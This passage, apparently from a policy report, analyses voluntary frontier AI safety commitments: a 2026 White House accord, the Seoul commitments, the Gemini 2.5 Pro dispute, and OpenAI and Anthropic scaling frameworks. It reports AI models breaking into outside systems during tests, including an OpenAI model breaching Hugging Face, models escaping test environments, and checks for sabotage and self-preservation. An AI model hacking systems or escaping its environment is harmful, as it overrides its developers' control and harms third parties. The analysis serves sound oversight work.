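Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company that ignored the accord might anger the President, lose government customers or face a claim that it had deceived the public. An existing consumer-protection probe makes the last risk more serious. These consequences all depend on someone discovering the breach, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

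### The case for acting voluntarily first

The accord's defenders can reasonably answer that a pledge with gaps is better than no rule, which was the likely alternative. Congress had passed none of the bills on frontier AI before it. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the technology's progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Speed also mattered because the incidents that led to the accord had already happened. Six companies signed the accord in one meeting, and if they keep to the timetable, each will have an auditor about three months later.

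Starting with voluntary measures can also produce better laws later, because nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model. Wang and colleagues, who are generally critical of how the 2023 pledge worked, recognise that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, apply the same approach in several countries and pursue goals other than avoiding legal liability. One company might have its auditor watch a training run as it happens, while another has its auditor attack the finished model. If the first method catches more problems, lawmakers can require it of everyone. A law passed before the experiment might have required the worse method. The ozone treaties also moved from general statements to detailed rules, though both treaties were binding.

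The administration's defence puts more weight on the companies' responsibility. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them. Developers do know their models best, which is a good reason to have them run the tests, but they also profit from release, which weakens the case for letting them decide whether the results are good enough. Trump added that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI, but there may be no criminal to pursue in cases like the Anthropic incidents, which began in the company's own tests.

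Huang argues that safety and commercial success go together. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes him as saying at the White House, "Safety is how trust is earned." This is true of failures that customers notice, since a bank will not buy an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. It is less clearly true of rare catastrophes, which would mostly harm people other than the buyers, or of risks that buyers cannot judge. Customers can reward a safer developer only if they can tell which one it is, so Huang's argument depends on credible audits, which the accord does not yet guarantee.

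The administration also prioritizes speed because of competition with other countries, above all China. The June order attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and makes "global AI dominance" a policy aim. On this view, strict rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. Amodei, who worries far more about the risks, used similar language after the meeting, saying the companies had to work together to win and to "win safely".

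The argument from competition is a serious objection to a long pause or a slow licensing system, but a much weaker reason to keep the four layers voluntary. If the companies can carry them out without losing their lead, they would not lose it under a law that required the same four layers. A defender of the voluntary approach could fairly reply that a statute brings lawsuits, paperwork and definitions that soon go out of date. Those drawbacks have to be weighed against the chance that one of the six companies, under pressure from a rival, quietly does less than it promised.

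Companies can also act on a voluntary accord without waiting for an international agreement. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement would need China's consent and a way for countries to check on each other, and might take years. Meanwhile, the companies could appoint auditors and stop their models from escaping test environments. These steps would not prevent a treaty, and audit methods that worked might make one easier to verify.

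Some sympathetic observers see the accord as unfinished. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that other questions about frontier AI remain open. The Atlantic Council (2026), in *What could make AI self-regulation work?*, goes further, concluding that self-regulation will need the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight.

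The critics object mainly to who is in charge. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His criticism fits the text closely, since the companies decide what their controls are for, hire the people who check them and meet among themselves to update the standards. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. That is probably too strong, since a company that takes the four layers seriously would catch some problems it now misses, but Pascal is right that the accord does not address the race.

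Even the signatories disagree about how much the accord achieves. Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", the same words Zuckerberg used. Whether it is wise to begin with voluntary action depends largely on which view proves right. A pledge is valuable if it leads to tested rules and then to a law, but if it persuades lawmakers that the problem is under control, it could leave the public worse off than an open failure to agree, which would at least keep up the pressure for a law.

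The record since 2023 gives some support to the pessimists. The companies intended their first pledge to last until regulation arrived, but three years later there was still no federal law, and the White House asked for another pledge. This shows that a voluntary pledge can go a long time without a binding law following it. It does not show that the first pledge delayed a law, because Congress was divided for other reasons.

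### How the two designs compare

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15 companies, and Apple in 2024 | Six companies |
| Models covered | New models above the industry's best (July) or the company's own best (September) | "Frontier models", without a definition |
| Risks named | Biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber, autonomous and societal | Cyber, biological and chemical, and models entering systems in unintended ways |
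| Checks on the company | Outside red-teaming of models, but no check on the pledge itself | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations and safety tests | None in the four layers |
| Dates | None for showing results | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, agreed later |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

In 2023 the companies promised to let outsiders attack their models, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept this or any other promise. The accord's biggest improvement is that it gives three groups at each company that job, though all of them work for the company or are paid by it.

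The accord also covers an earlier stage of development than the safety commitments of 2023, which were mainly about making products safe before their public release. The recent hacking incidents began in tests, some of them before the public could use the models. A developer that monitors its models during training may notice such behaviour sooner.

The accord only partly follows Wang and colleagues' first recommendation, precision. Its December and January dates are exact, and anyone can tell whether a company has formed a team or hired a firm. The substance is vaguer than before. "Areas like" cybersecurity could include almost anything or very little, and the accord sets no risk threshold at which a company must stop. It also omits some of the more concrete promises of 2023. None of its four layers covers the theft of model weights, the subject on which the companies had provided the least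 evidence.

The accord is better targeted than the earlier pledge. Most of its signatories build frontier models, although Nvidia earns most of its money from chips. Its four layers are about running such models safely, while the earlier pledge had a broader list that also covered watermarks and cancer research. But the accord's coverage is narrower. Eleven of the 16 companies that signed the earlier pledge did not sign this one, and no researchers or civil society groups did either.

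The public can verify less under the 2026 accord than it could under the 2023 pledges. Wang and colleagues could score companies on the 2023 pledges only because the companies had promised to publish their safety tests. If they scored the accord the same way in February 2027, they could probably establish which companies had named an auditor, but might learn nothing about what the auditors had found. The six-month report they recommended would be due at the end of March 2027, but no company has to write one.

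## The AI summits and the Seoul commitments

The White House pledges were promises to one government. A series of international summits that began in Britain in 2023 has tried to bring in more countries and companies, still without legally binding any of them. The most specific result came in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 AI companies promised to set risk thresholds and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. They also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, describing how they test for severe risks and respond to them. Four more companies signed later, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025.

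### How the summits work

The host government of each AI summit invites other governments, companies, researchers and civil society. According to Jackson's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the guests in Seoul included representatives of 20 governments, the European Commission and the United Nations, as well as academic institutes, civil groups and companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Governments signed the declarations there, and companies signed the safety commitments. Researchers and civil society groups could lobby over both texts, but they were not signatories, so they could not press for changes by refusing to sign.

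Some of the work continues between summits. The governments at the first summit called for a scientific review, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its independent writing team, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has full control of the content and makes no policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise the team, and companies and civil society groups comment on drafts. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States.

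Several governments have also set up institutes to test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute has tested them since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Unlike the White House pledges, such institutes provide expert staff whom the companies do not pay. But the British institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees to hand it over.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

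Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", among them misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. Eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the access they had agreed to.

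Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit together in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. China did not sign but did not rule out taking part in future, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. On the second day, ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including the risk of AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Thresholds set by governments would have held every company to the same limits, but two years later companies were still setting their own.

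By the third summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, political support for putting safety first had weakened. US Vice President JD Vance argued there that "pro-growth AI policies" should take priority over safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final text, which pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). China signed it, but Britain did not, even though it had started the summit series largely because of severe risks.

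India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Its New Delhi Declaration received 88 endorsements, including from the United States, Britain, China and the EU (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed it later (Free Press Journal, *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*). The declaration's voluntary principles fall under seven headings. One is secure and trusted AI, and the others include economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources.

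The agenda therefore moved from the dangers of the most capable models towards sharing AI's benefits. Most of the governments in New Delhi regulate no frontier developer. Bengio and colleagues estimate that probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so access is pressing there. If the summits had covered only severe risks, they might have kept their focus but lost most of their members. People who worry most about catastrophe may still see the change as drift. Because of the wider agenda, governments have done little through the summits to develop the thresholds they discussed in Seoul, and the companies' 2024 commitments remain the series' main text on when to stop developing or deploying a model.

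### The eight clauses

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The signatories came from six countries: the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The document, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered clauses:

- Clause I: assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Companies should also consider the results of outside evaluations, again "as appropriate".
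- Clause II: set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close each model is to them. Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples, and seek input from trusted parties, including their home governments as appropriate.
- Clause III: describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
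- Clause IV: set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- Clause V: keep investing in the ability to do all of this, and take account of new standards and research.
- Clause VI: keep to the first five clauses, and assign staff and resources to the job.
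- Clause VII: be open with the public about how the company is carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments, as appropriate.
- Clause VIII: explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess the risks of models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

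The introduction to the Seoul commitments repeats most of the 2023 White House pledge, including the promise to report publicly on what models can do and where they fail. It also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons.

Clause IV is stronger than anything in the two White House texts, neither of which contains a condition for stopping. It applies to development as well as release, so a company could in principle have to abandon a model it never meant to sell. But the company sets the threshold and judges whether a model is below it. Suppose a developer's threshold for intolerable risk is a model that "substantially" helps a novice grow a dangerous virus. In its tests, novices with the model complete a third more of the steps than novices with a search engine. If the developer's managers conclude that a third is not substantial, they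 can release the model and say they have kept the promise.

The drafters seem to have foreseen this, because they added that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not specify who would make that assessment. A heading above clause VI describes the companies as "accountable", but the clause covers only internal arrangements. Clauses VII and VIII give outsiders some information but no power to impose consequences.

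### Who published a framework

Three of the original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies before the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Google DeepMind had issued its first version only four days before the summit. The other signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to produce theirs. On 7 February four more companies joined: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

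METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what each signatory had published, gave this picture in March 2025, about a month after the deadline:

| | Original 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
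| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit organisation that monitors technology companies, graded the original 16 companies nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the Seoul commitments. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both are on METR's list of companies that have published a document. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus, and six companies received an F.

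The number of companies with a framework then stopped growing. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, lists the same 12 companies as in March. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reported that Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no published framework in July 2026. The reviewers also told Mistral to publish a full framework.

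Companies that missed the deadline faced no formal consequence. The UK government's list of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated on 7 February 2025, three days before frameworks were due, so any company that never published one is still listed alongside those that did.

Seventeen Chinese developers made commitments separate from Seoul's in late 2024, including to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout development and deployment (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025). But DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of China's leading developers, never signed the Seoul commitments, and neither had published a framework by July 2026.

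### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days it had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It had published no results from safety tests. Nolan and Kahn identified three sets of promises that Google appeared to have broken: the 2023 White House pledge, a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted later that year, and the Seoul commitments. The information then came out in stages:

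- On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, explained that there was no safety report because the release was "experimental". Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a report at the full launch.
- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. It did not mention outside testers.
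- On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. It now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.
- In late June, Google published a longer technical report.

When the first card appeared, a Google spokesperson called the suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the "meager" card might mean that Google had released the model before it finished testing.

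The missing results were of public interest. The May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached none of the capability levels at which Google's framework calls for stronger safeguards. But it did reach an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, so Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK (*Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). The signatories came from more than ten parties and included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They alleged that Google had released the model without the transparency that clause VIII required, and had refused to tell journalists whether government agencies had tested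 it. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model and the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that testers including the British institute had checked Gemini 2.5. It also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its public release, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers.

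Google's defence is strongest on outside testing. Under Clause I, a company must assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, but need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), states that outside testing focused on a preview version from 6 May, six weeks after the first public release, and did not cover the final model. Most readers of the clause would probably have expected better, but its wording doesn't rule out what Google did.

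The timing of the report is less clear, since none of the clauses gives a date by which a company must publish its results. There is a case for a short, fixed delay, because a same-day deadline might lead staff to rush their tests. PauseAI, in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of clause I by publishing late. But a report that appears after a model's first month does little for people who used the model during that month, or who were harmed by someone else's use of it.

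The critics have a stronger case on deployment and clause VIII. The commitments do not define "deploy", but a model can do the same harm whether or not its maker calls it experimental. Clause VIII does not explicitly require names or a separate explanation for each model, so Google could argue that a general description of its testing was enough. But the clause lists governments among the outsiders whose role a company must explain, and Google went almost five months without answering direct questions about the British institute's role.

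Nobody had the authority to settle any of this. The two host governments had announced the commitments without appointing anyone to interpret them, so the commitments lacked what Abbott and colleagues call delegation. The British institute could test models but could not rule on whether companies had kept their promises. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary at the time, had said before the 2024 election that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government had delayed its planned law. The parliamentarians could address their complaint only to the company they were accusing.

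An independent reviewer might have settled part of the argument. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies have outsiders check whether they follow their own frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. But each review would cover only one company's framework, so it would not establish a common meaning of "deploy" for all signatories.

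Google's later reporting was better. It published a safety report on its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, the same month it released the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has a section on outside testing, which was done on a similar earlier version. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with the British institute and again named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers. Public criticism such as the letter may have contributed to these changes, but so may the new EU duties for developers, which began to apply in August.

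Some companies did worse than Google in 2025. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by late August, more than a month after launching it. OpenAI also declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1, arguing that its reasoning models were better and so GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The Seoul text supports that argument, because it defines frontier AI as matching or exceeding the most advanced models. But GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had published a safety evaluation, and the public could not tell whether the improvement had brought new dangers.

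A more serious disagreement has since arisen over clause IV. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger line, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. Clause IV makes no exception for competitors' actions. The companies could answer that the introduction lets their approach evolve if they explain why. Critics could reply that it lets them change how they keep the promise but not weaken it. No summit body can decide which reading is correct in this case either.

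### What the summits achieved

The clearest achievement is the publication of frameworks. Three of the 20 signatories had one before Seoul, and 12 did within ten months, including the best-known American developers. Some would probably have published anyway, but the deadline seems to have mattered, since most of the new frameworks appeared between the Seoul summit and the weeks after Paris. Outsiders can now compare the policies and notice when a company weakens one, which is how the change to the pause pledges came to light.

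The commitments also reached companies in six countries within seven months of the first summit, which no legislature could have done. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, describes such commitments as a way to create a floor for agreement on preventing the worst risks, "while not a replacement for regulation". That is a fair defence of the Seoul text, though eight of the signatories lack that floor.

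Government testing has become more regular since the 2024 dispute over access. The British institute drew on two years of tests for its first public analysis of trends in frontier models. Developers sometimes give it access before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the British institute examined an early snapshot of an Anthropic model for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation. Testing still depends heavily on developers, which can decide to provide a model late, as the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows.

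The frameworks may have their greatest effect through legislation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that lawmakers have begun to build them into reporting requirements and to treat them as a way to hold companies to account. A voluntary commitment can thus supply the starting text for a law, as defenders of the White House accord hope. But Stelling and colleagues also found many of the companies' promises too vague to tell whether they had been kept. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework will be hard to enforce if the framework lets the company decide what following it means.

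## Company safety frameworks and the charge that vague thresholds permit scaling

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework. Critics charge that companies have worded their thresholds so loosely that they can keep scaling (training more capable models with more computing power, data and research) whatever the test results. This charge combines several complaints, some about vague wording and others that would apply equally to an exact rule.

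### From a test to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets out the steps in most detail. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause harm on that scale: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. For biology, the process runs as follows:

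1. Threshold. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021.
2. Tests. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker might get past the refusals. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached the threshold, and can add slower checks such as laboratory studies.
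3. Finding. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has reached the threshold. The scores inform this judgement but do not settle it.
4. Safeguards. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and watching for users who try to get around this.
5. Decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

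A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in early December, relies more on written argument than on fixed tests. Two of its four thresholds concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth covers the automation of research, above all AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep filters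 on the model's conversations, restrict access and pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" and early-warning thresholds that show when a model is close to one. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed available after it reached the warning threshold for cyberattacks.

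### Words without a measure

OpenAI gives figures for "severe", a word critics often criticize, but the later steps are vague. Suppose a model without safeguards would create a one in 100 chance each year of an attack that kills thousands, and safeguards would cut this to one in 1,000. OpenAI gives no figure for deciding whether the remaining risk is "sufficiently" small. It also does not specify how much help to a novice is "meaningful".

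Anthropic's weapons threshold has similar gaps. It applies to models that "significantly help" someone make a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, although for new types of weapon it sets a benchmark of an event at least as bad as COVID-19. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, but concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for their legal duties. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

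The thresholds for AI research include more numbers, but the numbers are hard to use. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is that a model brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold. The alternative test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning but is not quantified.

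Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. If more computing power and better methods normally improve models ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would produce two years' gains in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic must also find it plausible that AI caused much of the doubling. In July 2026 it clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old rate and AI tools only bring it back up to that rate. AI has then doubled the speed of progress compared with what would have happened without it, but the overall rate has not risen. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue and not accelerate. The distinction is sensible, but it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

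### The developer judges its own results

A company that profits from releasing a model also decides whether the model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and its chair, and can act without the group's advice. Outside organisations test a model only if OpenAI thinks it needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. It must also get one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, asks for it. The trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right.

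Those judgements are becoming harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was a threshold in its policy at the time. It added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the model's potential for sabotage as a precaution. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one in a new version of the policy.

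The reports do give outsiders specific claims to dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its case on misaligned models into numbered claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", and lists how each might be wrong. It also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, evaluates the assessment. METR has questioned the methodology but cannot make Anthropic change its conclusion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the dispute.

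A company can also misjudge a model in good faith. In summer 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test while OpenAI was not monitoring it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A second opinion from outside the company might have prevented that mistake, but more clearly worded thresholds would not have.

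### Duties that begin at release

Most of OpenAI's duties for a High model apply before release. During training, the company must protect the model against theft and other security threats, but it need not yet have the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI can therefore discover that a model has reached High and keep making it more capable. If the model reaches High in cybersecurity, the company must also have safeguards against misaligned behaviour before using it internally on a large scale.

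The reason for this arrangement is that a terrorist cannot ask for help from a model that only its developer can use, so safeguards against misuse can wait. This argument fails if the model itself is the danger, as it was in the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some unreleased models. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The rule does not require it to stop using or training the model during that time.

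Both companies have recently accepted that rules about release are not enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. A full "safety case" of the kind used in aviation was still an aspiration. Anthropic's October roadmap suggests pairing limits on dangerous releases with measures on the pace of research, and the company plans a framework for this by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)).

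### If a rival moves first

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

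These conditions rule out a full race to the bottom, but they still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If a rival had almost none, OpenAI could remove many of its own and still be the more careful of the two. The condition on overall risk limits this less than it seems, because a terrorist who can already use the rival's model gains little from a second one. Several companies could each reason this way, leaving the public with weaker protection from all of them.

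Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when Version 3.0 of its policy removed a public commitment not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That commitment was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* in May 2025. Under the original 2023 wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic said it removed the commitment because, if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore turned its more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

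For models past its AI research threshold, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor at or near that level has strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic would wait until its own were as good. In a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is probably when stopping would hurt Anthropic most, it would only "strongly consider" a pause.

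People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter in the LessWrong forum's thread on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the earlier policy had clearly been unconditional. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that the earlier versions had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to any developer about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. On their reading, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, and now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do.

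Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, partly because a company that breaks a promise to pause faces more public anger than one that publishes a worrying report. They came to see it more favourably because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would abandon under pressure. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. Mowshowitz is more critical, and writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that it considers reasonable.

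### Changing the rules

A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides.

A case from 2024 shows that a company can relax even a precise safety rule. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, but it completed one round of tests three days late. The next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse, which was harmless, and explained that the shorter interval had forced its staff to rush.

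Some framework revisions remove a whole category of risk. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and stopped treating nuclear and radiological risk as a tracked category, giving reasons for each. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological risks in version 3.0 of its framework without an explanation. They guess that the company no longer thought these risks were likely to be catastrophic.

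Other revisions make the rules stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust its power to demand outside reviews, and in July it required itself to disclose when it had cut material from a public report. It keeps the old versions online with a list of changes, so critics can see what it has weakened.

### One result under four clauses

Suppose a developer, halfway through training a model, tests it on 40 simulated company networks with modern defences. The model breaks into 14 of them without human help.

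The company has a loose clause: "If a model significantly increases the risk of severe cyberattacks, we will sufficiently reduce that risk before release." Its managers have to decide whether 14 out of 40 is a significant increase. They point out that the simulated networks had no security staff on duty and that skilled human hackers could have done equally well. They decide the increase is not significant, and training continues.

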